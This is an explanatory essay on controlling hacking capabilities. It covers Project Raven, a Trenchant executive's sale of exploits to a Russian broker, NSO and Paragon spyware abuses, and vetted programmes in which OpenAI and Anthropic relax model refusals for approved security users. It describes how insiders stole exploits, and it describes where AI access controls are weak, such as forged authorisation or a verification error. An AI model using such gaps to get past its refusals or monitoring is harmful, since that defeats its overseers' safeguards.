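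Christopher Bing and Joel Schectman of Reuters exposed Project Raven in January 2019. Their main named source, the former NSA analyst Lori Stroud, had reason to present her role favourably, but they also interviewed other former staff and saw internal documents. American prosecutors described much of the later history in court papers in 2021.

### From advice to surveillance

The work started in about 2008, when a consultancy run by Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism adviser, helped the UAE plan a unit to watch suspected terrorists. American contractors later supplied the staff. By 2014 the contractor was CyberPoint, a Maryland company that also helped the UAE defend its computers.

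Stroud joined that year after Marc Baier, a former NSA colleague, recruited her. She told Reuters that managers gave her two briefings on her first day. In one, they said she would help protect the UAE from hackers. In the other, they said this was a cover story and that Raven's real job was to break into the devices of the UAE's targets. Recruits who had expected defensive work therefore learned the truth almost at once, but only after they had left their old jobs and moved abroad.

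The Americans chose the method of attack and prepared the software, but an Emirati usually pressed the key that launched it. This let the Americans say they had only given advice.

Some targets were members of Islamic State, whom the NSA would also have wanted to monitor. Others were critics of the UAE, including the British journalist Rori Donaghy and the Emirati human rights activist Ahmed Mansoor. A UAE court later sentenced Mansoor to ten years in prison.

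Around the end of 2015, the UAE moved the project to DarkMatter, an Emirati company. The American staff could join DarkMatter or go home, and many stayed. In 2016 they began using Karma, a tool that could take data from an iPhone without its owner clicking on anything.

In 2017 Stroud found Americans among the targets. "I am officially the bad kind of spy," she later told Reuters. She complained, and her managers put her on leave and took her passport. After she got home she talked to the FBI. Its agents had questioned her at an airport the year before but learned nothing.

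### What the export licence covered

American law treats some kinds of help to foreign governments as arms exports, even if no weapon crosses a border. The State Department must approve these "defense services", which can include helping a foreign intelligence agency to hack. CyberPoint had approval through a technical assistance agreement. According to the court papers, the agreement required the company to get permission before releasing information about hacking techniques, and prohibited targeting American citizens, residents and companies.

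The agreement belonged to CyberPoint, so it stopped covering Baier and two colleagues, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, when they moved to DarkMatter. CyberPoint had repeatedly told its staff that they would need separate approval to do such work for the Emirati company, but the three men went ahead without it.

But the licence did little to protect the UAE's critics even while it applied. Raven was already spying on Donaghy and Mansoor when CyberPoint held the contract. The terms in the court papers protected Americans and American techniques but did not mention journalists or dissidents of other nationalities.

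Each step could look lawful to the person taking it. Recruits started with an American employer, a State Department licence and a former NSA colleague who vouched for the job. The NSA had also paid them to spy on foreigners, and the UAE, like the United States, decided for itself who threatened its security. An analyst used to receiving target lists from her own government might not ask many questions about a list from an ally.

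The move to DarkMatter changed the legal status of the work almost completely, but the daily work changed very little because much of the staff and all of the targets stayed the same. Some junior staff may have assumed that lawyers had dealt with the legal change, but the three managers have a weaker excuse because CyberPoint had warned them. Every NSA employee learns not to spy on Americans without legal authority, so Stroud recognised the targeting of Americans as a violation, though she had not seen the surveillance of Donaghy that way.

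### The 2021 settlement and limits on later employment

In September 2021 Baier, Adams and Gericke settled charges of conspiring to break export and computer-crime laws between January 2016 and November 2019. They agreed to pay $750,000, $600,000 and $335,000 respectively, and prosecutors agreed to drop the charges after three years if the men kept to the terms. The men had to cooperate with the FBI, give up any security clearances and accept a lifetime ban on holding American clearances. They also accepted restrictions on future work, including a ban on jobs that involved hacking for intelligence.

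More than five years had passed since they left the licensed employer. The penalties were also mild for people whom the government accused of helping a foreign state break into phones, and nobody went to prison. Gericke had meanwhile become an executive at ExpressVPN, which sells privacy software. The company knew about his background when it hired him and kept him on after the settlement. His new job used much of the same knowledge, but it was allowed because the work was defensive.

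Congress later restricted former intelligence staff more generally. Rules passed in 2022 bar people who held certain sensitive posts from working for any foreign government for 30 months after they leave, and from ever working for the governments of a few countries, including China and Russia. The rules also cover work for companies controlled by foreign governments, and former staff must report foreign government work for five years. Agencies can grant waivers.

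These rules might not have prevented Project Raven. Stroud joined it soon enough after her NSA work to fall within the 30 months, but a government that had licensed CyberPoint might well have granted her a waiver. The UAE is also not on the permanent list, so a recruiter could wait until the 30 months had passed. Software changes quickly enough that some of a hacker's knowledge would be out of date by then, but skill at finding weaknesses and choosing targets lasts much longer.

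The rules are more useful for removing doubt. Someone offered a job at DarkMatter today would find it harder to believe that taking it was an ordinary career move.

### How a zero-day exploit works

A zero-day exploit uses a flaw in software, for instance to make a program run an outsider's instructions. "Zero-day" means the software's maker has had no days to fix the flaw, usually because it doesn't know the flaw exists.

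One exploit is rarely enough to take over a modern phone. The attacker may need one to run code in the browser, another to escape the restricted area the browser runs in, and a third to control the operating system. Hackers call this sequence a chain. An exploit that does only one of these jobs can be valuable to a buyer who already has the others.

A seller who regrets selling an exploit cannot take back the copied file or check that the buyer has deleted it. The only remedy is to fix the software flaw that the exploit uses, and someone must first report that flaw to the software's maker. The fix also makes the exploit useless to its original owner and the owner's lawful customers, so Trenchant could not protect the public from a stolen exploit without giving up its own product.

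In Project Raven, fixing software flaws weakened the team's hacking tools but did not remove its skill in using new ones. According to the court papers, Apple updated the iPhone's software in September 2016, which made Karma much less useful. DarkMatter then built Karma 2 around a different flaw. The FBI told Apple about that flaw in the summer of 2017, and Apple fixed it in August. Both versions still worked on phones without the updates.

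### The market for exploits

DarkMatter could also use flaws found by others. *MIT Technology Review* reported in 2021 that an American company, Accuvant, had sold the UAE an iPhone exploit. Private firms also supply Western governments. *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia* (Uren, 2025) defends this arrangement. The NSA can afford its own developers, but it will not want to share its best exploits with the FBI, which has less skilled targets and may have to explain its methods in court. Many smaller agencies legitimately need hacking tools but cannot realistically make their own.

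Other buyers can go to brokers such as Operation Zero, a Russian company active since at least 2021 that says it sells only to customers outside NATO. The Hacker News' *Defense Contractor Employee Jailed for Selling 8 Zero-Days to Russian Broker* (2026) reports that the company has offered up to $4 million for exploits against the messaging app Telegram and $20 million for tools that break into iPhones and Android phones.

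Buyers and sellers in this market have little reason to trust each other. A buyer cannot be sure that an exploit works until he has it, but a seller who hands it over for testing has nothing left to sell. An exploit may also stop working the day after the sale. Contracts therefore spread out the payments. The buyer pays some money after confirming that the code works and more for as long as it continues to work, which gives the seller a reason to maintain it.

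### Peter Williams and the eight components

Peter Williams sold exploits to Operation Zero while he was still working for an approved supplier, so a limit on later employment would not have stopped him. Williams, an Australian, spent several years at the Australian Signals Directorate, his country's counterpart to the NSA. In 2016 he joined one of two firms that the American defence contractor L3Harris later bought and merged into Trenchant. Trenchant finds software flaws and sells exploits to the United States and its closest allies. Williams moved to its Washington office in 2023 and became general manager in October 2024.

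Williams had first contacted Operation Zero in April 2022, under the name John Taylor. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*, by the journalist Kim Zetter, uses court records to describe the deals that followed. He signed a first contract for about $240,000 in cryptocurrency. In December 2023 he agreed to sell another tool for $2 million, in line with a price the broker had advertised that September. He sold the last one in June 2025 for $500,000.

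He stole at least eight exploit components in all. The contracts promised him up to $4 million, and the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* says he received $1.3 million. Some contracts also paid him for support after the sale, in one case $10,000 a month for at least three months. He could earn more by updating an exploit after the software's maker had fixed the flaw. Operation Zero was therefore buying some of his skill as well as Trenchant's files, and that skill could make patching, the one remedy against a stolen exploit, less effective.

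The usual estimate of the damage is $35 million. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* says that Williams admitted costing his employer that much. But the number seems to have come from Williams, who told the FBI that two of the eight tools were worth about that much. His lawyer complained that the defence had too little chance to question the company's claimed losses. Zero Day later reported that the court ordered him to pay Trenchant and L3Harris $10 million, on top of $1.3 million he already owed. These sums don't include any harm to people whose phones may have been hacked.

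In February 2026 a federal judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison. Prosecutors had asked for nine years.

### His explanation

In letters to the court, Williams said that he had been suffering from depression, anxiety and burnout and had money troubles, but he did not claim that these had caused his crimes. His wife described the pressure of his work, and his brother said that Williams had felt financial strain as the family's only earner. Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* also reports the prosecutors' reply that Trenchant had paid Williams more than $2.25 million while he was stealing from it, including over $775,000 in 2024, and that he had spent more than $700,000 on holidays.

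The two accounts are compatible. He could have felt short of money despite his very large salary if he spent more than he earned, and depression may have made him more reckless. The evidence does not support the idea that a better salary would have kept him honest. His high pay may even have helped to hide the thefts, because colleagues would not be surprised to see an executive with expensive watches.

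Williams's lawyer argued that the tools were unclassified commercial products and that Williams had picked those he thought "least likely to create harm". The lawyer also said there was no evidence that Williams knew or intended that the broker, Operation Zero, would sell them to the Russian government. It's hard to give the second argument much weight, since Operation Zero publicly advertised that it sold to the Russian government. Prosecutors said Williams chose the broker because it paid the most, and they did not claim that he wanted to help Russia.

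Vetting Williams when he joined the firm in 2016 would have turned up little. He had already worked for an intelligence agency, and his first known sale came six years later. By his own account, his depression began only in early 2020.

### The leak inquiry

Trenchant kept its most sensitive code on a network with no connection to the internet. This protected it from outside hackers but not from Williams, whose "super user" access let him see all the network's data, activity and logs. No alert went off as he downloaded the code to a portable drive in Washington and Sydney, moved it to his own computer, removed anything that pointed to him or the company, and sent it to the broker.

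In October 2024, the month Williams became general manager, Trenchant learned that a foreign broker had some of its code. According to Zetter, the warning came from the FBI. The company began an internal inquiry and put Williams in charge of the person conducting it. The inquiry found no breach of the secure network, except that a former employee had improperly connected a device to the internet.

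In February 2025 Williams suspended a developer in a video call. The company later fired him, and he learned from colleagues that it suspected him of leaking exploits for Google's Chrome browser. He told TechCrunch, a technology news site, that he had worked only on iPhones and had no access to the Chrome exploits. Prosecutors said Williams stood by while a subordinate took the blame. It is unclear whether Williams deliberately steered the inquiry towards the developer. It is also unclear from the court documents whether the stolen tools included any for Chrome.

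The FBI had begun its own investigation in November 2024. Williams knew about it and still sold the last component in June 2025, days before he met FBI agents. On 2 July he told them how an insider could most easily steal the code, and he later admitted that this was the method he had used. The U.S. Attorney's Office says his dealings with the broker continued after this interview. At least some of these were payments for the June sale, because the contract spread them over several months. On 6 August agents confronted him with his contracts and payment records, and he confessed.

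Forty months had passed since the first sale, ten of them after Trenchant learned of the leak. An inquiry that reported to someone outside Trenchant might not have caught Williams sooner, since even the FBI took about nine months, but it would at least have included him among the suspects. According to CyberScoop, the criminal case does not accuse Trenchant or L3Harris of wrongdoing.

### Where the stolen tools went

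Two pieces of evidence show that the tools spread beyond Operation Zero. Williams discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had sold, and he then sold the Russians at least one more tool. The US Treasury says that Operation Zero resold some of what it bought from him to "at least one unauthorized user", whom it does not name. In February 2026 the Treasury imposed sanctions on the company, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk and several associates, which makes it harder for them to do business but does not recover any files.

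Nobody has publicly presented conclusive evidence that an attack used one of the eight components. Prosecutors have not said which software the components targeted, so outside researchers don't know what to look for.

One candidate is Coruna, a kit of iPhone exploits. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes 23 exploits, combined into five chains, that target iPhone software released between September 2019 and December 2023. Google's researchers first captured parts of the kit in February 2025, when a customer of a surveillance company was using it. That summer they found a suspected Russian espionage group using it through compromised Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put it on fake financial sites to steal cryptocurrency.

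Some of this fits the Williams case. He sold exploits to a Russian broker from 2022, a suspected Russian group later had the kit, and its developers wrote their comments in native English. But the connection is an inference. In its report, Google names neither the kit's maker nor Williams, and says it is unclear how the kit passed from one group to the next. English-speaking developers work for many companies, and the suspected Russian group could have bought the kit elsewhere. Coruna also uses two of the same flaws as Operation Triangulation, an earlier campaign against iPhones, but two teams can find the same flaw independently, or one can copy an exploit it has caught.

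Coruna is better evidence of what can happen to exploits in general. SecurityWeek reports that the phone-security firm iVerify, which studied it separately, called it the first publicly observed mass exploitation of iPhones. Within about a year, a tool that had been used for carefully targeted surveillance was being used to rob ordinary people. Ars Technica's *Feds take notice of iOS vulnerabilities exploited under mysterious circumstances* (2026) adds that Apple had already fixed all the flaws by the time Google saw Coruna exploiting them. The kit still worked because many people had not updated their phones.

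Russian state hackers seem to rely on this regularly. Lecigne's *State-backed attackers and commercial surveillance vendors repeatedly use the same exploits* links a group known as APT29, with moderate confidence, to attacks through Mongolian government websites in 2023 and 2024. The attacks used flaws that already had fixes. Antoniuk's *Russian state-linked hackers target iPhone, Android devices in zero-click espionage campaign* (2026) reports that the same group later attacked visitors to Ukrainian, American and European websites in this way. One of its tools was DarkSword, which researchers suspect a commercial company made. None of this points to Williams either, but it shows that fixing a flaw stops a sold exploit from working only gradually, as people install the fix.

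### Whom the controls exempted

The controls on Project Raven applied to the employer rather than to the employees who had the skills. When those employees moved from CyberPoint to DarkMatter, the State Department's licence did not transfer with them. They still remembered the rule against targeting Americans, but at DarkMatter nobody independent of the client checked whether they followed it. Stroud's objections went to the people running the operation.

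Trenchant had much stronger controls. It kept its code on an isolated network, recorded activity on it and investigated when something went missing. But the general manager was in charge of all these measures. He could read the logs, and he supervised the investigator. The company watched him least because he was senior, although he had access to everything.

Trenchant's problem looks easier to fix. Exploits are files on a network, so a company can apply the two-person rule by requiring a colleague's approval before anyone copies them to a portable drive. It can also send a copy of the logs to someone outside the manager's control, such as a security office at the parent company. These measures would have made Williams's thefts considerably harder, though he might have persuaded a subordinate to approve a transfer. Uren expects governments to respond mainly by asking for better personnel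 security. Watching senior staff as closely as junior ones would help more than adding background checks.

The two-person rule cannot control how a former NSA analyst uses her skills, but the US government can still license employers, restrict jobs and prosecute people who return home or want to keep their citizenship and savings. These powers give it some influence over people who intend to return to America eventually, as most of Raven's staff did, but much less over those who are content to stay in Abu Dhabi.

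## Spyware licensed to governments: NSO Group and Paragon

Peter Williams's buyers received files that Trenchant could not switch off. A company that licenses a complete spyware system keeps more control, because its customers depend on it for servers, updates and support. The best known of these companies is NSO Group, founded in Israel in 2010. Its product, Pegasus, breaks into a phone, copies messages and other data, and can turn the phone into a listening device. Some Pegasus attacks are "zero-click", meaning they work even if the phone's owner never opens a link.

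NSO says it licenses Pegasus only to government agencies, which promise to use it only against terrorism and serious crime. It can cut off an agency that breaks the promise.

### The terms of a Pegasus licence

NSO Group's *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2021* (2021) describes how the company chooses its customers. NSO scores each country using published ratings of press freedom, corruption and the rule of law, then considers the agency, the product and the length of the proposed contract. It had ruled out more than 55 countries altogether, and in the year to April 2021 it rejected about 15% of potential new Pegasus sales over human rights concerns.

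NSO's contract forbids customers from targeting people for their political opinions or for lawfully defending human rights. Customers must get written approval for surveillance from an independent authority and tell NSO about any misuse they learn of. If a country's law defines terrorism very differently from the contract, the contract's definition applies. The contract explicitly protects dissidents, but the known terms of the American licence for Project Raven did not mention them.

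NSO can limit how many phones a customer monitors and in which countries, but it says it cannot see whom the customer is targeting. The system records its use in tamper-proof logs, which the customer keeps. NSO can demand the logs during an investigation and suspend a customer who refuses. Customers have a legitimate reason for this secrecy, since a police force would not want a foreign company to know whom it suspects.

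Between 2016 and mid-2021, NSO disconnected five customers after investigating misuse, and by then it had also ended its dealings with another five over human rights concerns. It estimated the lost revenue at more than $100 million. NSO Group's *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2023* (2023) says that the company had opened 19 investigations since 2021 and dropped six customers. It had 60 customers in 2021 and 56 in 2023, so it dropped roughly one in ten over three years.

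Outsiders cannot check these figures, because NSO does not name its customers. NSO later disclosed less. In its January 2026 report, it did not say how many customers it had, or how many it had refused or dropped, according to The Record's *Spyware maker is hijacking diplomatic efforts to limit commercial hacking*.

### How misuse came to light

Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, and the human rights organisation Amnesty International examine phones for traces of spyware. They and Meta's messaging service WhatsApp have uncovered many of the known cases, often after a target became suspicious.

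| Target | When | Who noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed Mansoor, Emirati activist | August 2016 | Mansoor, then Citizen Lab | Days |
| About 1,400 WhatsApp users | Spring 2019 | WhatsApp | Weeks |
| Krzysztof Brejza, Polish politician | 2019 | Citizen Lab | Over two years |
| Two Serbian journalists | Early 2025 | Amnesty International | Weeks |
| Fewer than ten WhatsApp users, mostly in Jordan and Lebanon | 2026 | Some of the targets | Before any infection |

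The short delays mostly involve suspicious-looking messages or attacks that passed through a company able to detect them. A target who notices nothing has no reason to have the phone examined. The table also leaves out any misuse that NSO discovered and stopped privately, though its own figures suggest this is uncommon. NSO looked into 12 reports of misuse in 2020, and 11 of them came from outsiders.

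Brejza was running the opposition's campaign in Poland's 2019 election when the country's anti-corruption bureau, an approved NSO customer, infected his phone with Pegasus. He told Rijtano (2026), in *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware*, that the attackers took 85,000 messages covering ten years, and that national television broadcast altered versions to discredit him. NSO says Pegasus cannot alter anything on a phone. Both could be true, since anyone with copies of the messages could have edited them afterwards.

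Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in October 2018. His widow, Hanan Elatr, sued NSO in the United States, alleging that someone had used Pegasus against her in the months before the killing. According to Citizen Lab's *Spyware Litigation Tracker*, a court dismissed the case in 2023 because it had no jurisdiction over NSO, and she lost her appeal in 2025. The courts therefore did not decide whether her allegation was true. NSO has denied that its technology had anything to do with the killing.

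The technology site Motherboard also reported in 2020, citing former employees, that an NSO employee visiting the United Arab Emirates around 2016 had used a customer's Pegasus system to target a woman he knew. The customer noticed a login outside office hours, and NSO fired the employee. The customer had a strong reason to investigate because an outsider had used its system without permission, but it would have had much less reason to report surveillance that its own officials had ordered.

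### The WhatsApp lawsuit

WhatsApp sued NSO in October 2019 over the attack on 1,400 of its users. According to court filings made public in 2024, a customer entered a phone number and NSO's system did the technical work of installing the Pegasus spyware. NSO had long maintained that it had a smaller role, only supplying Pegasus for governments to operate. Just Security, a website on law and national security, reports that NSO leased a server from another company. WhatsApp said that this server was in California and that attackers had used it in more than 700 messages sent to install Pegasus.

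Judge Phyllis Hamilton ruled in December 2024 that NSO had broken federal and California laws against hacking. NSO supplied tools to others, but it was liable for its own conduct because it had accessed WhatsApp's servers.

The ruling does not mean that NSO knew who the 1,400 people were, since a company can run the system that breaks into a phone without knowing whose phone it is. But NSO designed the system, so it partly chose not to know. It could have designed one that gave it more information about the targets, though some governments would probably have refused to buy it.

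In May 2025 a jury ordered NSO to pay about $167 million in punitive damages, on top of roughly $440,000 in compensation. *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million* (Kovacs, 2025) reports that Hamilton found the punitive award excessive and reduced it that October to about $4 million, for a total of about $4.4 million. NSO's estimate of its lost revenue works out to about $10 million for each of the ten customers it had given up by 2021, so the reduced damages cost it less than losing one average customer.

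The injunction could harm NSO more. Hamilton permanently barred the company from targeting WhatsApp and its users after finding "no dispute that the conduct is ongoing", according to Al Jazeera's *Court bars NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users* (2025). NSO appealed the injunction.

In June 2026, WhatsApp asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt. Meta's *Fighting Spyware* (2026) says that people linked to NSO tried to trick users into opening malicious links and created test accounts on WhatsApp. Mint's *WhatsApp accuses Israeli spyware NSO Group's Pegasus of targeting users again* adds that one link imitated the website of the broadcaster France 24. Meta did not say which government it thought was responsible.

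Hamilton refused to hold NSO in contempt in October 2026. According to Smalley (2026), in *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*, WhatsApp relied on one Meta investigator, who said he had linked 23 new accounts to NSO by their technical characteristics. WhatsApp would not explain his methods in detail because it feared this would help spyware companies avoid detection. The judge said WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" and had not produced clear and convincing evidence. Apple had dropped its own case against NSO in 2024 for a similar reason. Someone who discovers misuse may therefore have to choose between proving it in court and protecting the methods needed to detect further misuse.

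### Paragon in Italy

Paragon Solutions, founded in Israel and now under American ownership, sells a similar product called Graphite. The company presented itself as a more responsible alternative to NSO. On 31 January 2025 WhatsApp announced that it had found about 90 people targeted with Graphite. One was Francesco Cancellato, the editor of Fanpage, an Italian news site that had exposed fascists in the youth wing of Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni's party. Others included Luca Casarini and Giuseppe Caccia of Mediterranea, a charity that rescues migrants at sea.

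Paragon had sold Graphite to Italy's intelligence services. In June 2025 it told the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz* that it had offered the Italian government and parliament a way to check whether anyone had used its system against Cancellato. It said it ended its Italian contracts because the authorities did not accept the offer. Italian officials replied that letting a foreign company examine their records would have endangered national security. El Periódico's *Un periodista, un móvil infectado por un software israelí y una pregunta* (2026) reports that they also said the two sides had decided together to end the contracts.

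That month COPASIR, the parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, reported that the services had used Graphite against Casarini and Caccia with proper legal authorisation. It found no evidence that they had targeted Cancellato. The activists dispute the legal justification. Paragon's contract reportedly prohibited targeting journalists and civil society groups, so surveillance of the activists could have been lawful in Italy and still have broken the contract.

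Prosecutors in Rome and Naples later had experts examine the phones. *Caso Paragon, depositata ai pm la consulenza* (2026), from the Italian journalists' union FNSI, quotes the prosecutors' joint statement of March 2026. The experts found traces on the phones of Casarini, Caccia and Cancellato, all from the early hours of 14 December 2024, and thought the three attacks might belong to a single campaign. WhatsApp had therefore warned Cancellato about seven weeks after the attack.

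The prosecutors also examined the Graphite server at AISI, Italy's domestic intelligence agency. Its log recorded that night's operations against the two activists but nothing against Cancellato. If the log was complete, this is fairly good evidence that AISI's system was not used to attack him. But an unrelated customer choosing the same night would be a remarkable coincidence. Paragon might be able to help identify the attacker, but *Spyware Graphite, Paragon non risponde alla magistratura italiana* (Violante, 2026) reported in June that the company had not answered requests prosecutors sent through Israel.

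### When an off switch gives control

A provider that can switch its product off controls how the product is used only if it learns of misuse, is willing to lose the customer, and is free to act under its own government's licence.

NSO and Paragon have mostly learned of misuse from other people. NSO claimed in 2021 that allegations of misuse amounted to less than 0.5% of the times customers had used Pegasus over three years. That figure is a poor measure of how often misuse occurred, because people who don't know their phone was hacked cannot complain. If only one misuse in 20 led to an allegation, an allegation rate of 0.5% would mean a misuse rate of 10%. The company later reported fewer allegations and credited its compliance work. That work may be part of the explanation, but attacks could also have become harder to detect.

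Regular inspections of the customer's logs would find misuse that no target had noticed. NSO Group lists on-site audits among the measures it may impose on riskier customers. But agencies have good reason to resist such audits, and the Italian authorities turned down a check on a single named journalist. An independent body in the customer's country could inspect the logs without revealing secrets to the company. The European Parliament recommended in 2023 that such bodies have access to the data needed to investigate abuses, and that governments notify people they have surveilled. Saskia Bricmont, who served on the parliamentary inquiry, told Rijtano that neither the European Commission nor the member states had followed up.

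A company can cut off a customer without proof of misuse. NSO's contract treats a refusal to cooperate as sufficient grounds for suspension, and Paragon says it left Italy on much the same grounds. This is an important advantage over criminal prosecution, because a provider with poor information can still penalize a customer for secrecy, as long as it is prepared to lose the sale.

Both companies have cut off customers, so their threats to do so are credible. NSO's 2023 report says it also turned down about 10% of potential new sales because of human rights concerns. But cutting off a customer costs the company income, and the people who decide have an interest in that income. In 2021 the NSO committee with the final say over risky sales consisted of the chief executive, the executive chairman, the company's top lawyer, a founding partner of the investment firm that owned NSO, and an adviser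 to that firm.

Publicity gives a vendor a reason to drop a disgraced customer, because keeping it can put off others. Paragon left Italy only after Cancellato's case had become a scandal. But publicity doesn't always seem to be enough. The Record reports that the Serbian case in 2025 was the third time in two years that Amnesty had found Pegasus used against Serbian civil society. If the customer was a Serbian agency, NSO either had not cut it off or had restored its access.

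Governments can penalize companies that tolerate misuse. In 2021 the United States put NSO on its Entity List, which restricts American companies from supplying it. In February 2026 a Greek court convicted four executives linked to Intellexa, which sells a rival product called Predator. It was the first criminal conviction of its kind in Europe, according to Rijtano, though the court suspended the sentences pending appeal. The American pressure may not last. NSO has lobbied to get off the list, and Panagiotopoulos (2026) notes in *Will NSO's US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump?* that it appointed David Friedman, a former American ambassador and friend of President Trump, as its chairman.

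The third condition depends on Israel, which treats Pegasus as a defence product. Israel's defence ministry must license each sale, and the buyer signs a declaration to the ministry about how it will use the product. The ministry can therefore block a sale that NSO wants, and NSO says the ministry has refused several licences. In November 2021 the Israeli newspaper *Calcalist* reported that Israel had cut the list of countries eligible to buy such tools from 102 to 37.

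A government may also want a sale to continue when the company wants to end it. *The New York Times* reported in 2021 that NSO cancelled its Saudi contract after Khashoggi's murder, that the Israeli government encouraged it to keep working with Saudi Arabia, and that it resumed within months. Israel was then seeking closer relations with the Saudis. NSO could legally have refused, but it needs the Israeli defence ministry's approval for its other exports. Licensing therefore helps to stop misuse that embarrasses Israel, but it is an obstacle when the customer is a government Israel wants good relations with.

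Even if NSO cuts off a customer promptly, the customer keeps the data it has already copied. NSO's contract mentions deletion as a possible remedy, but the customer has to carry it out. The customer can also look for another supplier. Biselli (2026), in *Der Angriff auf uns ist Teil eines Angriffs auf die Demokratie*, reported in November that investigators had found advanced spyware on the phone of Giorgia Linardi, a spokeswoman for the sea-rescue group Sea-Watch. The spyware was apparently a different product from those used against rescue activists in earlier cases. Sea-Watch filed a criminal complaint to find out who was behind the attack.

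## Trusted access to AI models for security and biology work

NSO has had about 60 customers at a time, all of them government agencies. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sell to the general public and cannot vet everyone who signs up. They relied mainly on models that refused dangerous requests from anyone. In 2026 both companies began to relax some of these refusals for people and organisations they had vetted.

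### Why the wording of a request is not enough

In computer security, honest and hostile requests often use the same words. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code". That request could come from a programmer who wants to fix the flaws or a thief who has a copy of the code and wants to use them to break in. Defenders sometimes need exploits too. A company with hundreds of reported flaws will want to know which ones an attacker could use, and a working attack is the most convincing proof.

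A model that refuses all such requests blocks a lot of honest work, and the loss has grown as models have improved. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it.

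If a request doesn't make its purpose clear, a developer can consider who is making it. A bank's security team probably wants to protect the bank, so a request for an exploit is less worrying from that team than from an anonymous account.

*Asymmetry by Design* calls the strategy "differential access" and sets out three versions of it. Under Promote Access, developers should spread lower-risk capabilities widely, especially among strategically important defenders. Under Manage Access, they should control the distribution of medium-risk capabilities and give priority to certain defenders. Deny by Default is the strictest version, but IAPS, the think tank that published the work, adds that developers should try to give defenders an advantage even then. One developer can use all three at once because the risk depends on the task. For example, it might let everyone check code for flaws, let vetted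 testers write exploits, and keep its most dangerous capabilities for a few organisations that protect power grids.

### Applying for OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI started its programme as a pilot in February 2026. In April, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 early participants, mostly financial and technology companies. One was iVerify, the phone-security firm that had studied the Coruna exploits. By late 2026 the programme was called Daybreak, and OpenAI described three levels of access.

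| Level | Who can have it | What the user gets | Typical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Anyone | Normal refusals | Reviewing and patching code |
| Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some general models | Analysing malicious software, checking that a fix works |
| Red | Approved organisations | Fewer refusals on more models, plus models specialised for security | Writing exploits, breaking into systems with permission |

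Blue users can use OpenAI's flagship model, Astra, with normal refusals, or a less capable model with fewer refusals. Red users can use Astra with fewer refusals, but they need another approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model.

An individual can apply only for Blue. She must be at least 18, pay for a subscription and turn on a stricter form of login that disables passwords and codes sent by email or text. This login requires a hardware security key, a small device holding a secret that nobody can copy off it. She then goes through an identity check, and OpenAI decides whether to admit her. The key protects against a thief who tricks an approved user out of her password, and it makes an account harder to lend to someone far away, but it does not stop an approved user from misusing the model herself.

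A company first fills in an application form. Persona, an identity-checking firm, verifies the business, and OpenAI then decides whether the company is suitable and for which level. Companies on the Red level must make staff log in through the company's own system (single sign-on). By default, a company whose software sends requests to GPT-6 Cyber must also give OpenAI a list of the internet addresses the requests will come from.

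The reduced refusals are off by default, even after a company is approved. An administrator has to enable them for chosen staff, or for a particular project if the company's own software sends the requests. Someone using Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, through a ChatGPT login must also turn on Daybreak before making a request. These steps keep the weaker safeguards away from people and products that don't need them. A bank, for example, would not want its customers to be able to get exploits from a customer-service chatbot that runs on the same model.

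For the company's first request, OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* suggests asking for a working exploit against a publicly known flaw in React, a popular web-programming library, and running it only on a local machine. The model may still refuse some later requests, even from Red users.

### Rules for the company and rules for the employee

Customers may not resell Daybreak, build it into products for other people or let outsiders use it. OpenAI directs companies that want to serve outside clients to a separate partner programme. Some of Daybreak's rules apply to the approved company and others to the person using it.

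| Rule | Who must follow it | What backs it up |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the business check | Company | OpenAI withholds access |
| Use single sign-on for Red | Company | Login settings |
| Call GPT-6 Cyber from listed addresses | Company | Requests from other addresses fail |
| Give access only to approved staff | Company's administrators | Login settings and trust |
| Keep customers and other outsiders out | Company and employee | Mostly trust |
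| Use the approved account and turn Daybreak on | Employee | Normal refusals apply otherwise |
| Test only systems one owns or has permission to test | Company and employee | Trust, remaining refusals and monitoring |

Software enforces the rules about accounts and addresses fairly well. The rule about permission matters most for preventing harm, but it relies heavily on trust because OpenAI usually can't tell whether a server's owner has agreed to a test. A tester could paste in a forged letter of authorisation or lie.

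OpenAI also leaves much of the vetting of employees to their employer. Its instructions for companies describe a check on the business but no identity check on each employee, so an employee could get help writing exploits with less direct scrutiny than a lone applicant faces for Blue. This is reasonable if the employer knows its staff well and removes access for people who leave, but a careless employer weakens the whole arrangement.

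OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access* that the measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse", but that they reduce the risk when combined with its other safeguards.

By August 2026 OpenAI was telling users that it had corrected "a technical issue in our verification process" and removed access from the individual Blue accounts affected. The removals suggest that the error had given access to people OpenAI had not properly verified. OpenAI did not say how many accounts were affected, what had gone wrong or whether anyone had misused the access.

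Those users could apply again, with no guarantee of success. At the time, OpenAI allowed no retries or appeals after an ordinary failed check. According to later instructions from OpenAI, some applicants can try again, but support staff cannot overrule the result or explain the checks behind it.

OpenAI could remove the access from its own computers, but not any exploit that those users had already obtained.

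### Project Glasswing and the two versions of Claude

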